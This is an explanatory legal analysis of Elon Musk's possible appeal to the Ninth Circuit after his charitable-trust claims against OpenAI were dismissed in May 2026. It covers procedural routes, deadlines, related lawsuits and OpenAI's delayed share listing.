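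An appeals court reverses a ruling like this only if the judge abused her discretion and the mistake probably affected the outcome. Musk could argue that he gave his money partly to promote safety, so the jurors needed to understand what was at stake. That is a reasonable argument about whether OpenAI broke a trust, but the case was decided on when Musk should have suspected a breach, and the argument has almost no bearing on that. Unless he can point to excluded evidence about his own knowledge, this looks like the weakest of the available grounds.

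He might also turn his complaint about an "activist" judge into a formal charge of bias. Out of the jurors' hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" and said Musk was building his own for-profit AI company in "the exact space". In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a judge's critical or even hostile remarks during a case ordinarily do not prove bias. Gonzalez Rogers's remarks were fairly mild, and she had ruled for Musk on his right to sue and on letting the case go to trial.

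### The judge's reasons

After a trial with an advisory jury, Rule 52 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to "find the facts specially" and state her conclusions of law separately, either aloud in court or in writing. She must do this so that the losing side and the appeals court can see what she decided and why. An ordinary jury does not have to explain its verdict.

On 18 May the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, that she had always said she would accept its verdict. Musk could make a serious argument from these remarks, because they sound more like deference to a jury than a judge's own weighing of the evidence. If she simply deferred to the jurors, nobody with the authority to decide the case made a finding in the way Rule 52 requires.

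OpenAI would answer that a judge can adopt an advisory verdict if she agrees with it, and that her readiness to dismiss "on the spot" shows that she did. She heard the same eleven days of testimony as the jurors. A few paragraphs would probably be enough for the written ruling she promised, if she identified the events that should have alerted Musk and explained why Altman's reassurances did not excuse his delay.

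Even if the judge's findings were too thin, the Ninth Circuit would usually send the case back for her to explain her reasoning, or decide the appeal anyway if the record made that reasoning clear. Musk could therefore win on Rule 52 and get only a longer ruling with the same result. The rule is more useful to him in support of another ground. For example, if the findings don't show whether she considered the 2023 investment as a separate breach, the appeals court would have less reason to assume that she did.

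### What OpenAI could still argue

A party that won at trial can defend the judgment on other legal grounds in the record, including some the trial judge rejected. OpenAI could therefore ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal even if the court disagreed with the ruling on timing. Its best option is to argue that Musk has no right to sue, because that is mainly a question of law.

The dispute is partly over which edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential legal handbook, applies. The second edition, from 1959, expressly excluded settlors, the people who create trusts, from those who can sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the third edition includes them. The California Supreme Court relied on the second edition in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), and OpenAI argues that no California court has adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers answered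 that California courts treat the third edition as an update and that she did not need a case adopting each phrase of it.

They also disagree about a 2005 case, *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation*, in which a California court let a donor sue over money for a professorship. OpenAI says the donor could sue only because the gift agreement gave it a right to the money back if the university broke the terms. Musk has said he kept no right to get his donations back. The judge pointed out that the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor. Her reading fits the facts better, but another court could reasonably disagree. The Ninth Circuit could also ask the California Supreme Court to decide the question.

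Musk's use of intermediaries is another obstacle. OpenAI argues that Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI, so any trust was created by them and not by Musk. It relies on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue his donor-advised fund over excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk is suing the charity that received the money, over a gift he had recommended. According to OpenAI's motion, no earlier decision had allowed such a claim. The Ninth Circuit must confirm that a claimant has the kind of injury the federal Constitution requires, so it might examine this point even if OpenAI does not raise it.

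The argument that Musk attached no conditions to his gifts depends more on facts, and an appeals court would be unlikely to settle it. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and its lawyers say Musk had access to the filings and did not object. They also say the conditions he claims merely repeat the public promises in OpenAI's founding documents, which apply to every donation. They say that when he gave specific instructions for a gift of Tesla cars to four named employees, those employees received them.

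Other evidence supports Musk. When Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, he replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360. These exchanges show that the nonprofit structure mattered to Musk, but it is less clear that he made it a binding term. When the judge refused his injunction in 2025, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show he would probably win, Law360 reported.

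The jurors also left open OpenAI's defences of unclean hands and laches. To prove unclean hands, OpenAI would have to show that Musk's attempts to recruit its staff were unconscionable and directly related to his claims. Musk could reply that he now wants any money to go to the charity, so rejecting his claim would punish the charity for his behaviour. That seems a fair answer on the money, but less so on his request to remove Altman and Brockman, because removing them would also help his own company.

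Even if the Ninth Circuit held that Musk sued within the legal deadline, OpenAI could still raise the defence of laches, arguing that he waited unreasonably long and that the delay harmed it because staff and investors had committed to the new structure in the meantime. Courts are usually more reluctant to apply laches when the plaintiff met the deadline, but the defence fits these facts well.

### What a reversal would give Musk

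A successful appeal would probably send the case back to Gonzalez Rogers. The Ninth Circuit could not declare that OpenAI breached a charitable trust unless the evidence allowed only one answer, and nobody has yet made findings on whether it did. If the court decided that she had used the wrong accrual rule, she would have to apply the right one, and she might again find that some or all of the claims were filed too late.

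If at least one survived, she would have to decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether the defendants broke it and whether their other defences succeeded. She might not need to hear the witnesses again, because the jury was advisory and she heard all the testimony herself. The parties could argue about whether to reopen the evidence or seat another advisory jury. She would probably keep the case, even though Musk called her an activist, because appeals courts rarely transfer a case to another judge.

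The court would return to remedies only after a finding of liability, and the remedies would depend on why Musk had won the appeal. Under continuing accrual, he could pursue gains from the 2023 investment but not from the 2019 transfer, and undoing the whole conversion would be harder to justify. Under the repudiation rule, the older events might re-enter the case. Either way, he would be asking a judge to disturb a restructuring that two attorneys general have allowed, and OpenAI could appeal if she agreed.

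## The route to the Ninth Circuit and where the appeal stands

Federal appeals courts normally take a case only after a final judgment, which settles every claim. The May trial, which Musk lost, covered three claims from a larger lawsuit, so he has to wait for the rest of the case to end or get permission to appeal early. As of 5 December 2026, there was no published report that he had filed an appeal or obtained that permission.

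### Why an appeal normally waits

The final judgment rule stops parties from appealing one ruling at a time. Without it, one panel of Ninth Circuit judges might study OpenAI's history to decide whether Musk sued in time, and another might study much of the same history two years later for his antitrust claims.

Musk could still appeal if he waited for a final judgment. The losing side can then challenge most of the earlier rulings that led to it, so he could contest the dismissal of 18 May along with older decisions, such as the dismissal of his racketeering claims. But the restructuring he wants to undo gets harder to reverse each year.

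The wait also leaves OpenAI's win slightly provisional. Under Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can revise a decision on some of the claims until she enters judgment on all of them. Gonzalez Rogers is unlikely to change her mind about the evidence, but if the California Supreme Court changed the law on deadlines before then, Musk could ask her to reconsider without going to the Ninth Circuit.

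### What is left in the trial court

Local News Matters reports that the three claims were separated from "dozens" and accelerated because of their importance to the public. Many of the others are no longer in the case, and most of Musk's remaining claims are about antitrust.

The current complaint, dated 22 May 2025, names Musk's AI company, X.AI Corp., as a plaintiff alongside him, as OpenAI noted in its summary judgment motion. The company did not exist when Musk made his donations, so it has no obvious interest in the charitable trust claim. But it competes with OpenAI, so it is a natural claimant under antitrust law. In the expanded complaint of November 2024, Musk's side alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had discouraged investors from funding rivals such as xAI.

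The trial probably made those claims harder to win. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that witnesses had testified at length about the intense competition in AI. The judge said one takeaway was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors, so a claimant usually has to show harm to the market as well as to himself. An agreement to keep money from rivals can still be unlawful in a crowded industry, but Musk would have to prove it before a judge who has already remarked on how much competition there is. Swift treats the second phase as only a possibility, "should he decide to pursue them".

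OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of trying to damage its ability to raise money through "misleading" attacks in the media and a "sham bid" for the company that February. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss these counterclaims on 12 August 2025. In the same order, she dismissed three of Musk's claims, two of them for racketeering, and barred him from bringing them again.

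The May verdict did not decide whether Musk's bid was genuine. OpenAI may also find it hard to prove that he cost it much money, because its valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024, four months before the bid, to $852 billion by April 2026. But even if the counterclaims are worth little, they affect the appeal because the case cannot end while they are pending, and Musk cannot withdraw them.

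### Permission to appeal early

Molo said on 18 May that an appeal should go ahead without waiting for the other claims and counterclaims, and that he expected to ask the court to approve this, according to Local News Matters. The usual route is a partial final judgment under Rule 54(b), which lets the losing side appeal some of the claims in a case while the others remain pending.

The judge can enter a partial final judgment if she has finally decided at least one whole claim and expressly finds "no just reason for delay". The first condition should be easy to meet once her decision is in writing, but the judgment would have to name every claim it covers, because Musk could appeal only those. Fortune, relaying CNBC, quoted the court as dismissing the claims of "breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment", with no mention of Microsoft. Law360 reported that she dismissed the Microsoft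 claim aloud as well.

The second condition leaves Gonzalez Rogers more discretion. The US Supreme Court held in *Curtiss-Wright v. General Electric* (1980) that a judge should weigh fairness to the parties and the efficient running of the courts. Appeals courts respect the trial judge's view of what is fair, but they check for themselves whether the finished claims overlap too much with the unfinished ones. In *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2015), a lawsuit over government surveillance, the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal because of such overlap, even though the trial judge had approved it. The Ninth Circuit could therefore decline to hear Musk's appeal yet, even if he persuades Gonzalez Rogers to allow it.

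Musk has a good argument for appealing before the remaining claims are resolved. The judge separated the three claims from the rest and tried them first. Whether he should have suspected a breach of trust by August 2021 has little to do with whether OpenAI kept investors away from its rivals. If the Ninth Circuit is going to revive the trust claim, everyone would also be better off knowing before OpenAI's structure has been in place for several more years.

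The main argument against granting the request is the counterclaims, which concern Musk's conduct as a competitor, as does OpenAI's unclean hands defence. If the Ninth Circuit sent the trust claim back, Gonzalez Rogers might have to go through some of the same evidence twice. That is a real drawback, but it arises only if Musk wins, and his appeal would be about timing. She has more reason to grant the request than to refuse it.

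OpenAI's position on the request is not public. It might prefer an early appeal, because a company that plans to sell shares would like the dispute over its structure settled. But it might prefer to wait, because a court becomes less willing to undo that structure with each passing year.

Musk has other possible routes, none of them as good:

- The judge could certify a single question of law for immediate appeal under a federal statute, section 1292(b) of Title 28. The Ninth Circuit could decline to hear it. This suits a dispute over the right accrual rule, but not one over what Musk knew.
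- A party can appeal immediately when a judge refuses an injunction. Since April 2026 Musk had been asking mainly for court orders, such as one undoing the restructuring, so he could argue that the dismissal refused them. Courts apply this exception narrowly, because many plaintiffs could say the same.
- Both sides could give up everything that is left. Musk and xAI would drop the antitrust claims, OpenAI would drop its counterclaims, and the judge could then enter an ordinary final judgment. Musk would probably have to abandon the antitrust claims for good, which may not be much of a sacrifice after what the judge said about competition.

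### The deadlines on the way

The judge still owed the parties a written ruling when they left court on 18 May. After that, the steps to a decision are as follows, using the standard federal time limits:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Written ruling | The judge gives her findings of fact and her conclusions of law | No fixed limit |
| Partial final judgment | She decides whether the three claims can go up early | No fixed limit |
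| Notice of appeal | Musk files a short document saying what he is appealing | 30 days after the court enters the judgment |
| Opening brief | Musk sets out his arguments | 40 days after the trial record is filed |
| Answering briefs | OpenAI and Microsoft respond | 30 days after Musk serves his brief |
| Reply brief | Musk answers them | 21 days after they serve theirs |
| Argument and decision | Three judges usually hear the lawyers and then rule | No fixed limit |

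The Ninth Circuit sets its own schedule in each case and often grants extensions, so the deadlines for briefs are less strict than they look. The 30-day deadline for the notice of appeal is much stricter. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a man had appealed too late even though he filed within the time a trial judge gave him, because the judge had mistakenly allowed three extra days. A party with a good excuse can get a short extension, but only if it asks in time.

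The 30th day after the verdict was 17 June 2026. Musk did not necessarily lose his right to appeal by letting that date pass, because the 30-day period starts when the court enters a judgment he can appeal, and an oral dismissal of three claims in a larger case is not normally one. If he relies on the exception for injunctions, he has less time, because the 30 days would run from the order refusing the injunctions.

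He could also go back to Gonzalez Rogers first. Within 28 days of a judgment, a party can ask the judge to amend her findings or hold a new trial, and the time to appeal then starts only when she rules on the request. This would be sensible if her written reasons turned out to be thin.

Civil appeals that reach oral argument in the Ninth Circuit commonly take one to two years from the notice of appeal. If the judge entered a partial final judgment in January 2027, Musk would have until February to file, and a decision would probably come between early 2028 and early 2029. The court can move faster when a party shows good cause. Without a partial judgment, he would have to wait until the antitrust claims and the counterclaims are resolved, and no trial date for them has been reported.

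### What has happened since May

Very little about the appeal has become public since the week after the verdict. The latest dated report, Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* of 26 May, describes Musk's legal team as preparing an appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase. That information may be older than the report, since the passage repeats almost word for word the opening of Swift's article from the day of the verdict.

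There appear to be no published reports from June to early December of a settlement, a judgment, a Rule 54(b) motion, a notice of appeal, a brief or the written ruling that Gonzalez Rogers promised. Some of these may still exist, because reporters often miss routine filings and a ruling of a few pages could have gone unnoticed. Reporters would be less likely to miss a notice of appeal from Musk against OpenAI, so he most likely had not filed one by 5 December. The court's docket, number 4:24-cv-04722, would show whether he had.

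Some headlines suggest that Musk has already appealed. AI Productivity's *Musk Files Ninth Circuit Appeal After OpenAI Case Dismissed on Technicality*, for example, is based on a post on X in which Musk said only that he would appeal. The post had no legal effect, and there was no written judgment to appeal on the day he posted it.

In July 2026, Musk filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit in a separate lawsuit, which accuses him of defrauding Twitter's shareholders. Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss* reports that he wants the court to review two orders in that case. A search for Musk and the Ninth Circuit can easily turn up that appeal instead of news about the OpenAI case.

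Two other lawsuits involving OpenAI are also easy to confuse with this one. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed the suit on 15 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate the secrets. Any appeal from her decision would concern Li, not Musk's donations.

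The other is an antitrust suit in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, has settled with Apple, but the case against OpenAI continues. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused to let OpenAI see the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims. The Texas claims are separate from the antitrust claims still waiting in Oakland, and an appeal would ordinarily go to the Fifth Circuit, not the Ninth.

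### The stock market listing

Musk's lawsuit had threatened to undo OpenAI's restructuring and disrupt its plans to sell shares to the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026). Three days after the verdict, a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that OpenAI aimed to file for a listing within days or weeks and go public in the autumn.

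Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported on 8 June that OpenAI had submitted a confidential S-1, the document a company must register with US regulators before it sells shares, but had not settled the timing of its listing. Three weeks later, OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.

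*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. He gave a different reason, the work needed on "safety and alignment" and on cooperation between the industry and governments. The most recent account, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), dated 1 December, puts the listing in the first half of 2027. It adds that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and names no source for this, so the new date is less certain than Altman's statement about 2026.

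None of these explanations mentions Musk's appeal. The appeal may have been a minor consideration, but it is unlikely to have caused the delay, because OpenAI was ready to go ahead right after the verdict, when it already knew he meant to appeal.

OpenAI has not made its S-1 public, so it is not yet known how the company describes the lawsuit to investors. US securities rules generally require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, and to disclose important lawsuits and risks in it. The dispute with Musk would almost certainly qualify, whether or not he has filed a notice of appeal by then.

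An appeal alone would not stop OpenAI from listing its shares. The dismissal stands unless a court overturns it, and the 2025 restructuring remains in force. Musk could ask for an injunction to block the listing while the Ninth Circuit considers his case. He would have to show that he is likely to win, or at least has a serious case, and that without the injunction he would suffer harm that money could not repair. Gonzalez Rogers refused him an injunction in March 2025, and his chances look worse now that he has lost at trial.

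The appeal poses a small risk of a very large loss for investors. The orders Musk wants could wipe out much of what a new shareholder paid for, but he would first have to win the appeal, then the merits, and then the argument over remedies. Buyers might ask for a slightly lower price because of the risk, but it would deter few of them.

An OpenAI listing in the first half of 2027 would almost certainly come before any decision from the Ninth Circuit. By then, pension funds and ordinary savers might own shares in the company, and a judge would be even more reluctant to undo the restructuring at their expense. Musk therefore has good reason to hurry if he still wants it undone.
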